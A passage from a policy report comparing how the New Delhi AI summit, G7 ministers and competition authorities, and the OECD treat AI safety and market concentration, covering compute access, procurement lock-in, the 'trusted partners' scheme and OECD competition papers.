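India was still interested in safety, however. Days before the declaration, the Press Information Bureau (2026), the Indian government's press office, summarised national guidelines that recommend creating an AI safety institute but put innovation ahead of restraint. Brookings, an American think tank, titled one section of its account of the summit "AI safety abides", but also called the event more of a trade show than a policy conference. That comparison seems fair, since the summit had about 600,000 visitors and more than 300 exhibitors.

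At Seoul, 16 companies had signed commitments on the safety of frontier models. According to Singh and colleagues, 13 developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, made two further promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, and to test the systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The usage information could be mildly useful to a competition authority, which needs to know what customers buy AI for before it can work out which products compete. It would be more useful alongside data on prices or how often customers switch, but Singh and colleagues don't mention a promise to disclose either.

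### How concentration became a question of access

Indian officials were still using the word "concentration" in November 2025, three months before the New Delhi summit, when India invited governments to join a working group on what it called democratising AI resources. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* (2025) includes an issue note on how the "uneven concentration" of computing power, data, advanced models and skilled people could leave many countries out of AI's benefits, particularly in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The officials also thought that wider access would reduce "systemic risks due to concentration" and make supply chains more resilient. The CMA made a similar argument in 2024, that a diversity of suppliers protects the rest of the economy.

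In their note, the Indian officials used "concentration" to mean how much of the supply a few countries hold, whereas a competition authority measures how much of a market a few firms hold. If one American cloud company built a data centre in each of the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration, the geographical concentration of computing power would fall sharply, but the company's market share would rise.

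The officials' three questions to the group followed from this diagnosis. They asked how cooperation could make AI resources more affordable, how countries could pool infrastructure, and what part development institutions, technology providers and rich countries could play. Technology providers were treated as helpers, and nobody asked how a provider's conduct might keep prices high or what a competition authority could do about it.

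The group's chair was Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian civil servant. According to the notes to *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, a podcast by Singh and Garg (2026), more than 30 countries took part, and the agenda was built from consultations so that the countries leading in AI would not set it. Members worried about the concentration of computing power, about data, and about "dependence on external platforms". The last worry is about firms, because a government that runs its hospitals on a foreign company's cloud depends on that company's prices and on its willingness to keep serving the country.

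The governments used milder wording in the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. They recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible, so that every country can develop and use AI for its citizens. They also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they described as a voluntary, non-binding framework to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems while respecting national laws.

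In diplomatic usage, to "take note" of a document is to acknowledge it without agreeing to it, so the podcast notes overstate the commitment when they describe the declaration as adopting the charter. According to the Carnegie essays, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, compared with 92 for the declaration.

As the governments describe the charter, its endorsers are asked to promote access in ways their own laws allow, but they are not required to act. The endorsers are countries and international organisations, so the charter does not apply to chip makers or cloud companies.

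The working group's other, more practical product is MAITRI, a proposed platform through which governments and researchers could share computing power, data and models. According to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), a summary of a summit session, Garg named six foundations for the platform: compute, capability, collaboration, connectivity, compliance and context.

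IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, lists twelve documents from the New Delhi summit on its *Key Outcomes* page. Only one title, that of a document on children, includes the word "safety", and none refers to competition or markets.

### A state that buys from the largest supplier

India's policy gives small firms access to computing power at a low price. Its Press Information Bureau advertises more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, at ₹65 an hour, or roughly 70 US cents. A start-up that needs 64 of them for 500 hours pays about ₹2.1 million, or $22,000. If the commercial price were ₹200 an hour, the same work would cost ₹6.4 million. The lower price lets some start-ups train models they could not otherwise afford to, which adds competitors at the model layer.

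The effect on the chip layer depends on whom the state buys from. Suppose chip makers sell a million AI chips a year, and the largest of them sells 600,000, or 60%. A government then buys 50,000 more and rents them out cheaply.

- If it buys them all from the largest supplier, that firm sells 650,000 of 1,050,000 chips, and its share rises to about 62%.
- If it buys half from the largest supplier and half from rivals, the share slips to 59.5%.
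- If it buys them all from rivals, the share falls to about 57%.

The start-ups get the same number of chips in each case, so access improves by the same amount whether market concentration rises or falls. A government that measures only access will not notice the change in concentration.

The later effect is probably larger than these two points or so either way. Programmers who learn on one maker's chips write software for those chips, and moving it to another maker's takes time and money. When the state replaces its chips four years later, its users will ask for the same brand. By then the government will have paid to train the supplier's future customers. A rival would have to offer a lower price and cover the cost of switching.

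This doesn't make the purchase a mistake. The largest supplier may have the best chips, and a rival's may be unsuitable or unavailable.

### The dispute over access and market power

Critics of the industry think the access agenda avoids the main problem. In July 2026 two alliances of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement ahead of a UN meeting on AI. CIPESA (2026), an African technology policy organisation, published it. The groups object that a few American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. They call this neocolonial because the firms grow rich and powerful while poorer countries bear much of the burden. On this view, a poor country that receives cheap computing time from one of these firms gets better service but is no less dependent on the firm.

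*Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a publication by the American research group AI Now Institute, accuses technology companies in its subtitle of having "rigged the AI market". Singh and colleagues cite it when they write that a handful of companies drive the way people talk about AI. The title is also a good description of a cloud provider's position when a state subsidises its customers. The state has paid the provider's bill even if a start-up fails, and a start-up that succeeds will need more computing power, which it will probably buy from the same provider.

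Large suppliers seem comfortable with the language of access. Business Today's *AI For All* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for broad access and warned that it would be dangerous for a single company or country to hold all the advanced AI. He may well mean it, but broad access also brings more customers to firms that sell AI, including his own, whereas an antitrust case could cost such a firm a good deal. The industry's leaders therefore very likely prefer discussing access to discussing antitrust.

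Supporters of the New Delhi approach reply that poorer countries need computing power before they can worry about who provides it. India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has about 3% of its data centre capacity, according to the Carnegie essays, and most poorer countries are worse placed. A country with no data centres has no domestic cloud market to keep competitive. Its competition authority, if it has one, could spend years investigating a foreign chip maker that has no staff or property there, and the country's universities would still have no chips.

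Indian officials made this case in public. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology* reports on an article in which Kavita Bhatia, the chief operating officer of the government's AI programme, and a co-author wanted countries to make AI instead of only taking it from others. The newspaper describes the summit as having shifted attention from the concentration of resources to their diffusion. *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, puts more weight on using AI than on building it. It welcomes the declaration's focus on diffusion and openness because long-term economic gains come from spreading a technology widely.

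The investments that companies announced around the summit give the reply some support. Two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, pledged $110 billion and $100 billion respectively, over seven to ten years. If they build what they promised and rent it out, they will compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at least in India. But Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services is to build a large data centre with OpenAI, so part of the new supply will come from companies that are already strong elsewhere. And if Reliance and Adani end up owning most of India's computing power, Indian customers will still face a concentrated market.

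The reply is persuasive about timing, but it does not address the terms on which a country buys. A government can buy chips now and still ask for conditions that keep the market open, such as letting users move their data and software to another provider without a penalty, letting the state publish the prices it pays, or giving a second supplier a share of each order. Such conditions are easy to include when a contract is signed and much harder to add once thousands of users depend on one system. The Observer Research Foundation, another Indian think tank, raises the same concern when it presents openness across cloud platforms and models as a way to prevent "vendor lock-ins". The idea was therefore familiar in New Delhi, though the declaration includes no such condition.

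A small country may not be able to insist on any of this, because when chips are scarce, the supplier can sell to a buyer who asks for less. The working group had about thirty members, and they would have more bargaining power if they bought together. The group discussed pooling infrastructure, which falls short of joint purchasing. Joint purchasing seems to be the main opportunity the access agenda has left unused, and it would not require anyone to start an antitrust case.

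### Access and safety

Wider access also affects safety. A white paper from the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2025) treats data and computing power as shared resources, and cites an official subcommittee's view that people need access to them to reduce AI's risks. For example, a Kenyan university would need to run a model many thousands of times to find out whether it gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili. Today mostly large companies and a few government institutes can afford tests on that scale.

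Access to chips can help a university test a model, but it can also help someone else remove the model's safeguards. The risk depends on what people get access to. In the declaration, the governments favoured open-source AI applications "where appropriate", and few people would worry about an app that identifies crop diseases. But the working group's list of resources also included advanced models, whose release nobody can reverse. The operator of a shared computing facility could at least check what its users are doing. The governments did not ask for such checks in the declaration, and because they left out risk altogether, it had no natural place for them.

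### The Geneva summit

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It has endorsed both the Paris statement, which mentions market concentration, and the New Delhi declaration, which does not, so it could cite a precedent for including the subject or leaving it out.

In the Carnegie collection, Singh and colleagues expect the emphasis on development to last, because a host would find it hard to reverse. They credit the Indian summit with introducing priorities that include making sure AI rules do not "entrench the existing concentration of technological capability". Here, too, concentration refers mainly to the gap between countries.

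Bharadwaj's essay suggests that the Swiss could try to get governments to agree on what security and trustworthiness require in practice. They could also open talks on an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, that would audit AI models independently. He notes that evaluations are expensive and that developing countries and start-ups have trouble getting them done.

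The second suggestion would help small developers compete by easing the burden of costly evaluations, though neither suggestion is a competition policy. If a public laboratory charged $100,000 for an evaluation that costs $2 million, a start-up could have its model tested and stay in the market. Somebody would have to pay the difference, and the laboratory would have to decide whose models to test first. Governments would also have to trust the laboratory's results enough to accept them at home, which even the members of the existing network of safety institutes have not promised to do for one another.

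## The G7: AI ministers and competition authorities on separate tracks

Since 2023 the G7 has dealt with both safety and competition in AI, but in two separate series of meetings. Leaders and digital ministers discuss the dangers of AI and how to get more people to use it. The heads of the competition authorities meet with officials who write competition policy, usually in the autumn. The G7 has no permanent staff, and its presidency passes to another member each January, so the new host largely sets both agendas.

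| Year and presidency | Leaders and digital ministers on AI | Competition authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Japan | Hiroshima principles and code of conduct (October) | Tokyo (November): digital markets |
| 2024, Italy | Ministers in Verona and Trento (March) | Rome (October): AI |
| 2025, Canada | Kananaskis summit (June); ministers in Montreal (December) | Ottawa (October): algorithmic pricing |
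| 2026, France | Ministers in Paris (May); Evian summit (June) | Paris (December): inputs for AI |

### The Hiroshima AI Process

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code sets out more detailed actions for each principle. Both texts are voluntary, and companies can use a framework run by the OECD to report how they apply the code.

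Most of the actions cover a model from development to use. The developer tests it, partly by red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find out how it fails. After release, the developer watches for incidents and misuse. It also publishes what the model can and cannot do, adopts policies for managing risk, guards the model against theft and, where possible, marks AI-generated content so people can recognise it. The other actions cover information-sharing, research on risks, work on problems such as climate change and disease, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

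None of the eleven concerns how a developer treats its rivals, but at least two affect competition between developers. One asks developers to share information about risks and incidents with each other, but most of them are competitors, and competition law restricts what competitors can share. Another asks them to secure their models, including the weights. This is a sensible protection against theft, but a firm can also cite security as a reason to keep rivals from connecting to its products.

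### Adoption and "secure" AI

By 2025 the G7 leaders were more interested in the use of AI than in its dangers. At Kananaskis, Canada, they issued a joint statement on AI for prosperity. CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* describes a coordinated effort to promote responsible development and adoption, with aims including economic growth and better public services. The leaders prioritized adoption by small and medium-sized firms, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026). Adoption, like access, does not necessarily give these firms more suppliers to choose from.

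Ministers for industry and digital affairs met in Montreal that December. The law firm DDG's *Artificial intelligence, digital economy and security* (2025) presents their declaration to businesses under the three headings in its title. The next meeting of digital ministers, in Paris on 29 May 2026, is more useful for comparing the two tracks because they addressed AI risk and competition in one text.

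In their Paris declaration, the G7 digital ministers (2026) accepted that AI systems can have design flaws and cybersecurity weaknesses, and that people may misuse them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They did not mention loss of control, one of Bletchley's two main subjects. They promised a "pro-innovation approach" to the risks they listed.

The wording had also changed since Hiroshima, from "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" to "secure, responsible and trustworthy" in the text the ministers wrote in Paris. They used "safe" and "safety" only when writing about children online. These forums do count design flaws as part of AI safety, but the change in wording follows the same direction as the summits.

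The ministers agreed on one new piece of work, in which France would start discussions with the OECD and members of the network of safety institutes on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. Like the network's common testing methods, this could lower costs for small developers, but the ministers did not present it that way or name the competition authorities among the participants.

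The declaration mentions competition between firms in one sentence of its introduction, which welcomes the coming meeting of competition authorities. The meeting "will examine competition in AI inputs", such as computing power, data, energy and talent. Competition is not one of the declaration's four priorities, which are secure AI, adoption, the resilience and resource efficiency of the digital sector, and the protection of minors. "Competitiveness" appears twice, both times as something AI or digital technology should improve.

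The passage on open models comes closer to competition policy, though the ministers put it under adoption. They published a common vocabulary for different degrees of openness, which they expected to help give users a greater diversity of models. Such a vocabulary would also be useful to a competition authority, because a model can be more open to some companies than to others. Meta's Llama licences, for instance, let most people use the models freely but required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The ministers also recognised that openness carries risks that need managing, but they did not say who should decide when the gain in diversity is worth the risk.

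The declaration is cautious overall, partly because of the Americans. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, calls AI's effect on energy the main sticking point with the United States. The French economy ministry had said that even the title of that theme, the environmental impact of digital technology, was a "red line" for Washington, according to Boursorama's *IA, cybersécurité, mineurs* (2026). The ministers wrote about energy supply and efficiency instead. The sentence welcoming the competition authorities' meeting stayed in, so the American delegation was willing to accept it. The delegation had much less to object to there because the sentence contains no commitments.

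### Evian and the supply of American models

Two weeks later, on 12 June, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The G7 leaders were due to meet at Evian three days later. Anthropic responded by shutting the models down worldwide without notice, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). The shutdown showed customers in the other six G7 countries that a foreign government could, within an afternoon, cut off a product they relied on.

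On the summit's last day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the leaders for a working session, along with executives from AI companies in the other G7 countries and one from India. Among other things, they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access to advanced American models. According to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the partners could be countries or companies and would use the models to build stronger cyber defences.

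Such a scheme is a security measure, but it also affects competition. Suppose two German firms sell software that finds security holes in hospital networks, and only one of them becomes a trusted partner. That firm can search a hospital's systems with the best model available, while its competitor has to use the second best. The hospital will probably choose the trusted partner, so an official concerned about hostile states will have determined which German firm gets the business. A competition authority could suggest ways to limit the harm to competition, such as published criteria for joining and a right to reapply.

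In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the G7 leaders assigned follow-up work to finance ministers and central bank governors, in coordination with financial supervisors and representatives of global financial institutions. The Straits Times describes the task as assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Bitter adds that the leaders gave the G7's cyber expert group the job of sharing information and good practice, and that they agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing models. None of these reported tasks went to the competition authorities. The financial officials may still have to consider competition, because a bank supervisor assessing the effects of a model's failure would need to know how many banks use it and what alternatives they could buy.

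The same statement does address another kind of unfair competition. The leaders warned about non-market policies and practices (NMPPs), such as state subsidies that let a country's manufacturers undersell everyone else's. Their complaint is about governments and mainly concerns competitiveness.

Medias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* reports that Macron proposed a further body, a platform on which a few democracies would agree on common standards for AI risk, to be finalised in September. He also promised more investment and computing power for French models, so that they could catch up within six to twelve months. According to Scott's (2026) *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, the European Commission had proposed laws to build up European chip and cloud companies, and Canada had announced public investment in AI infrastructure.

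These plans treat dependence on foreign suppliers as a problem of sovereignty. Ordinary competition policy would not have solved it. Even if a French hospital could choose among ten equally good American developers, the US government could with one order stop all ten from supplying it. A supplier in another country would help, and public investment might create one. But if a government then requires its hospitals to buy from that supplier, they again have no choice.

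### From Tokyo to the joint statement of July 2024

The competition track began under an earlier French presidency, when the authorities published a "Common Understanding" on competition and the digital economy in June 2019. It is the first entry in the G7 Research Group's *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers' Meetings*. Britain's CMA convened the next meeting in 2021 and published, with the other authorities, a compendium of what each country was doing about digital markets. German and Japanese authorities updated it in the following two years, according to the G7 competition authorities' *Compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025).

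The competition authorities met in Tokyo on 8 November 2023, nine days after the Hiroshima code appeared and within a week of the Bletchley declaration, both of which G7 governments had issued on the safety of advanced AI. The authorities adopted a communiqué on digital competition in general, which named generative AI as one of the newer technologies to watch.

On 23 July 2024 the heads of four American and European authorities went further, publishing a joint statement on competition in generative AI. They were Margrethe Vestager for the European Commission, Sarah Cardell for the CMA, Jonathan Kanter for the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, and Lina Khan for the Federal Trade Commission. They raised concerns about control of inputs, the extension of existing market power, and partnerships with smaller developers. They also warned that rivals could use algorithms to share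 sensitive information or fix prices.

The four officials offered three principles: firms with market power should deal fairly with others, products should be interoperable (able to work with other companies' products), and customers should have a real choice. They also promised to look closely at any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices in privacy or security, and stressed that each authority would keep making its own decisions.

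### What the authorities agreed in Rome

The G7 competition authorities took up the subject in Rome on 3 and 4 October 2024, and representatives of all seven countries and the European Commission adopted the Digital Competition Communiqué, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *G7 competition summit in Rome* (2024). Mintz's *G7 Competition Authorities, Including DOJ and FTC, Release Joint Statement on AI* (2024) notes that both American agencies took part. The Autorité de la concurrence reports that the authorities also published a paper on that year's discussions and that the OECD contributed a note on combining rules set in advance with investigations after the event.

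The communiqué begins with AI's benefits. In paragraphs 3 and 15, the authorities refer to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, an aim they took from the Hiroshima process. The Hiroshima principles, however, contain no equivalent reference to open markets.

The authorities' concerns about inputs and partnerships largely repeat those from July, but Norton Rose Fulbright notes in its account of the meeting that they also paid attention to hiring. Seven months earlier, Microsoft had hired most of the staff of Inflection, a small model developer, and licensed its technology. The CMA decided that merger rules applied to the deal even though Microsoft had not bought the company, then cleared it.

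Collusion is a different worry because it concerns firms that use AI more than firms that make it. Suppose three hotels in a town give their bookings and prices to the same pricing program. The program learns that if all three raise their rates from $150 to $180, few guests will go elsewhere, and recommends $180 to each of them. Guests pay more, even though the hoteliers have not spoken to each other. Competition law has long dealt with secret agreements between rivals, but an agreement may be hard to find in this case.

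The authorities then set out six guiding principles:

- fair competition
- fair access and opportunity
- choice
- interoperability
- innovation
- transparency and accountability

Choice and interoperability appear under the same names in the July statement. The authorities come closest to the Hiroshima code on transparency. They thought developers should tell authors and publishers when and how their work is used as training data, and Norton Rose Fulbright connects this with a French decision of March 2024. In that decision, the Autorité de la concurrence found that Google had used articles from publishers and press agencies to train its Gemini model without telling them or giving them an effective way to refuse. It fined Google €250 million for this and for breaking other promises about negotiating with publishers.

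The Hiroshima code covers the same conduct, since it asks developers to protect intellectual property in the data they use. A publisher whose articles went into Gemini could complain that Google had ignored the code, and Google could answer that the code was voluntary. It could not say that to the French authority, because it had given its promises to settle a competition case and they were binding. (The fine came before Rome, so it isn't a result of the meeting.)

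In paragraph 9, the most important for the relation between the tracks, the authorities repeat their promise to scrutinise claims that interoperability harms security. For example, a company that sells office software with its own AI assistant might refuse to let other assistants read a customer's email because a badly made one could leak it. The refusal would keep out competitors, but it may also be justified, since an assistant that reads email can be tricked by instructions hidden in a message.

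Somebody would have to test the rival assistants to decide this. Competition authorities employ mainly lawyers and economists, though some, including the CMA, also have data scientists. The safety institutes employ people whose job is to break AI systems. An obvious arrangement would be for the authority to ask the institute whether the danger is real and whether a narrower precaution would do, such as letting in only assistants that have passed a test. The authority could then judge the effect on the market. Without such help, it has to choose between experts paid by the company and those paid by its rivals.

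The authorities also thought they had to act early, while the market was still forming. Competition cases can take years. The Department of Justice sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the court ruled that Google had broken the law in August 2024, almost four years later. A case of the same length that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, would have reached a ruling in about September 2026. By then some of the firms it was meant to protect might have closed or sold themselves to the defendant. But an authority that acts early knows less, and may restrict a partnership that would have kept a small developer in business. The communiqué does not resolve this tradeoff and, as Mintz points out, contains no specific enforcement action.

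In paragraph 19 the authorities look to other forums for further cooperation, including the OECD, the International Competition Network and UNCTAD, all of which already bring competition officials together. In paragraph 20 they address a different audience and call for a "competition voice" in AI policymaking, which implies that policymakers had been working without one.

Suppose digital ministers are considering asking developers for a long safety report, which would burden small developers most. A competition official in the discussion could ask for a shorter form for firms whose models pose little risk, before the ministers agreed on the long one.

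### Ottawa and the American absence

The next meeting took place in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025, and its main subject was algorithmic pricing. Informed by an OECD paper, the authorities discussed recent cases, ways to detect the practice and its effect on competition policy. In effect, they followed up the concern about collusion raised in Rome and left the supply of AI for later. The pricing programs that worry authorities can be much simpler than frontier models. The authorities updated their compendium but seem not to have adopted a communiqué. The G7 Research Group lists communiqués for Tokyo and Rome, but only the compendium and the OECD paper for Ottawa.

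Accounts of who attended the Ottawa summit appear to conflict. MLex's *G7 regulators discuss algorithmic pricing, digital market risks at Ottawa summit* (2025), a summary of the Japanese authority's announcement, says that competition regulators "from the G7 countries" met. *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025), published by the host, Canada's Competition Bureau, lists delegates from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not the United States. The seven people in the photograph come from those same places. The American Department of Justice appears further down the page, in a general list of the G7's competition authorities rather than a list of attendees.

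The United States is the only G7 member missing from the host's list, so it very probably sent no delegation. Its officials may have been unable to travel, because the American government shut down on 1 October 2025, the day the Ottawa meeting opened, after Congress had not passed a budget. The absence may therefore not reflect a change of policy.

American policy had changed in other ways, though. Khan and Kanter left office around the change of administration in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under the previous administration, in case they burdened AI innovation too much. An executive order of June 2026 set out security measures for the most advanced models but no mandatory rules for their developers. Scott describes its goal as maintaining American dominance in AI. A government that wants its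 companies to lead the world has less reason to join the other six G7 governments in describing those companies as a problem.

The rest of the G7 had to be careful too. Before the Evian summit, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its tax on large technology companies, Medias24 reports. Canada had already given up a similar tax to save its trade talks. These disputes were over taxes rather than antitrust cases, but a competition authority planning to investigate an American chip maker might well worry about similar retaliation against its country's exporters, such as winegrowers.

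The United States continued to enforce competition law. The Department of Justice went on with the Google search case, and in September 2025, a month before the Ottawa meeting, the judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini app. That order probably did more for rival AI assistants than anything the G7 had published. But as far as the public record shows, American interest in joint positions had weakened by then.

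### Paris, December 2026: the inputs

The authorities returned to the supply of AI at a summit in Paris on 4 December 2026. The French competition authority and the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control hosted the summit, which covered key inputs into AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The notice does not list the delegations, so it doesn't show whether the United States came back.

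Inputs are a sensible subject because supply is most concentrated near the bottom of the AI stack. In Rome the authorities had discussed AI from chips to finished products. A meeting only on inputs can cover fewer markets in more detail.

Energy is the newest of the inputs that the digital ministers listed in May. A developer with money and chips still needs a connection to the power grid. Suppose a region can supply 500 megawatts to new data centres over the next five years, and one cloud company reserves 400 but needs only 150 at first. Its rivals have to share the remaining 100 or build somewhere else, whether or not the company meant to keep them out. A competition authority might object to the unused 250 megawatts, but an energy regulator could prevent the problem more easily with a rule that companies lose connections they do not use.

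The ministers also discussed energy in a separate part of their declaration, where they expressed concern about pressure on the grid and the resilience of the digital sector. They apparently left the question of who gets electricity when there isn't enough to the competition authorities.

### What passed between the tracks

Ministers were involved in the competition track from early on. At their March 2024 meeting in Italy, the digital ministers agreed on the plan for a competition meeting in Rome that autumn. Canada's competition authority (Bureau de la concurrence in French) listed the ministers' declaration and the Hiroshima principles as related documents for its release on the Rome meeting. The competition officials knew what the ministers' track had produced and used its language about safe and trustworthy AI.

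The ministers said less about the authorities' work. The authorities had asked for a voice in AI policy, and the ministers responded in May 2026 by welcoming a discussion that the authorities would hold among themselves. That welcome builds, in the ministers' words, on "ongoing discussions among G7 competition authorities", so they knew of the work. But they did not mention the six principles from Rome or the authorities' worries about partnerships. Nor did they ask the authorities to comment on the new work on risk assessment or to report back after the December meeting.

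The meeting schedule makes this worse, because the competition authorities met after the leaders' summit every year from 2023 to 2026. A conclusion reached in October or December comes too late for that year's leaders, and a few weeks later a new host takes over with its own priorities. In 2025, the authorities' conclusions could still have reached ministers, who met in Montreal in December, two months after the authorities met in Ottawa. But the authorities had been working that year on pricing programs, which had little to do with who supplies AI.

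Some distance between AI ministers and competition authorities is healthy. The authorities are supposed to decide cases without instructions from ministers, and a minister who has just announced a national AI champion is poorly placed to discuss its next merger with them. If the authorities regularly took part in the ministers' track, governments might press them to go easy on domestic firms for the sake of sovereignty. That is a good reason to keep ministers out of particular cases, but it shouldn't stop them from asking the authorities how a safety measure would affect small developers before agreeing on it, since many authorities already give that kind of advice at home.

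A modest change would be to hold the competition meeting in the spring and put its conclusions on the digital ministers' agenda. That decision now falls to the United States, which takes over the presidency in 2027 and can decide whether the competition authorities meet at all. It last held the presidency in 2020. The G7 Research Group's list of competition meetings has no entry for that year, but the pandemic also prevented the leaders' summit.

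## The OECD and the International Competition Network: standing bodies for each subject

The OECD has worked on competition since 1961 and on AI since 2016, mostly for the same governments and from one headquarters in Paris. Its committees keep the same subjects from year to year, unlike the summits and the G7. If its AI and competition delegates still work separately, the distance between forums cannot be the main reason. The International Competition Network (ICN) covers only competition because its members are all competition authorities.

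### The AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, better known as the AI Principles, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Digital Policy Committee proposed it after consulting more than 50 experts, and the OECD Council, on which every member has a seat, adopted it in May 2019. The Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more broadly on 3 May 2024. The Principles are not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to them to do their best to follow them.

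Five of the ten principles are for everyone who builds or uses AI, and the other five are recommendations to governments. Under the safety principle, AI systems should not pose unreasonable risks, even when people misuse them in foreseeable ways. In 2024 the Council added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

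Competition comes up in three places. The preamble includes it among the areas where AI may have unequal effects, and includes competition law among the existing frameworks relevant to AI. Under recommendation 2.3, governments should review their policies and rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

That goes further than any of the summit texts because it asks governments to act, but it only asks them to change their own rules. A government that scrapped a $1 million licence fee for AI developers would have followed the recommendation, even if one cloud provider served 80% of the country's developers and refused to host its rivals' models. The Principles do not mention market power or concentration.

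The preamble also links the two subjects by expressing the hope that trustworthiness will become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Firms would then compete on trustworthiness as they do on price. For that to work, customers need to be able to tell trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones and to have another supplier to switch to. Safety testing could help with the first condition and competition policy with the second.

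The OECD's seven aims for the 2024 revision include safety but not competition, although the CMA had published its second warning about foundation models three weeks earlier. The Council left the follow-up to the Digital Policy Committee's Working Party on AI Governance. The working party writes guidance, gives governments a place to compare experience, and must report to the Council by May 2029 on how they apply the Principles. It must prepare that report "in consultation with other relevant committees". The Council did not name the committees, but the phrase gives the Competition Committee a formal basis for contributing.

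### The Global Partnership and the Hiroshima reports

France, Canada and 13 other founding members launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 to turn such principles into practical projects. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and in July 2024 the members agreed in New Delhi to merge GPAI with the OECD's own AI work. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and started with 44 members. India, Brazil and several other countries outside the OECD take part on the same terms as OECD members, and the partnership makes decisions by consensus.

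British officials before Bletchley and the leaders at Seoul had named GPAI among the forums dealing with other parts of AI policy. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The last group helped small firms adopt AI. None of the groups was devoted to market power. The merger joined GPAI to the OECD's AI officials and did not change the Competition Committee.

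Since February 2025, the OECD has also run the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Developers fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes their answers without verifying them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to reply.

The questionnaire's seven sections cover how a developer identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes, how it organises itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it supports, and how its work serves wider human interests, but not market power.

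An extra question about which outside companies get a new model before its general release, and on what terms, could serve both safety and competition. Safety officials want to know who can use a powerful model early, while competition officials want to know which companies lack that access.

### The Competition Committee

Most delegates to the Competition Committee are senior officials from competition authorities. Competition Policy International's *Delrahim to participate in the OECD’s virtual meetings* lists 38 countries and the EU as members, with non-members and invited experts also taking part. Under the OECD's *Participation Plan*, countries that are candidates to join the OECD can attend all sessions except confidential ones, but cannot take part in decisions. The committee has one working party on regulation and another on enforcement. It meets twice a year, usually in June and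 December, and like most OECD bodies it works by consensus.

The committee can propose recommendations to the Council, as it has done on cartels (secret agreements between rivals to fix prices or share out customers). On AI, it has so far produced only discussion papers. OECD staff write a background paper, countries send written contributions, and delegates discuss them at a hearing or roundtable. The papers carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect members' views, so no government has to defend a finding or act on it.

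Each year the OECD invites a much larger group to its Global Forum on Competition. The December 2025 forum drew over 400 people from more than 112 countries and organisations, according to the OECD (2025), and its subjects included the effect of AI on competition.

### What the competition papers found

The first of the main papers, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence, data and competition*, is dated 6 May 2024, three days after the Council revised the AI Principles. It divides the supply of generative AI into three stages: training a foundation model, fine-tuning it for a purpose and deploying it. The staff thought it was too early to say how competition would develop, but they saw risks in the links between these stages and existing markets, and in access to good data and computing power.

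The OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025) records that delegates and invited experts disagreed about those risks at a hearing that June. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thought small firms could still enter the market, because companies with fewer than 50 employees were among the leaders and open models gave everyone else lasting access to the code. He also thought an early lead should build up more slowly for chatbots than for social media, because TikTok's algorithm changes every day as people use it, whereas new users improve ChatGPT only slowly and indirectly.

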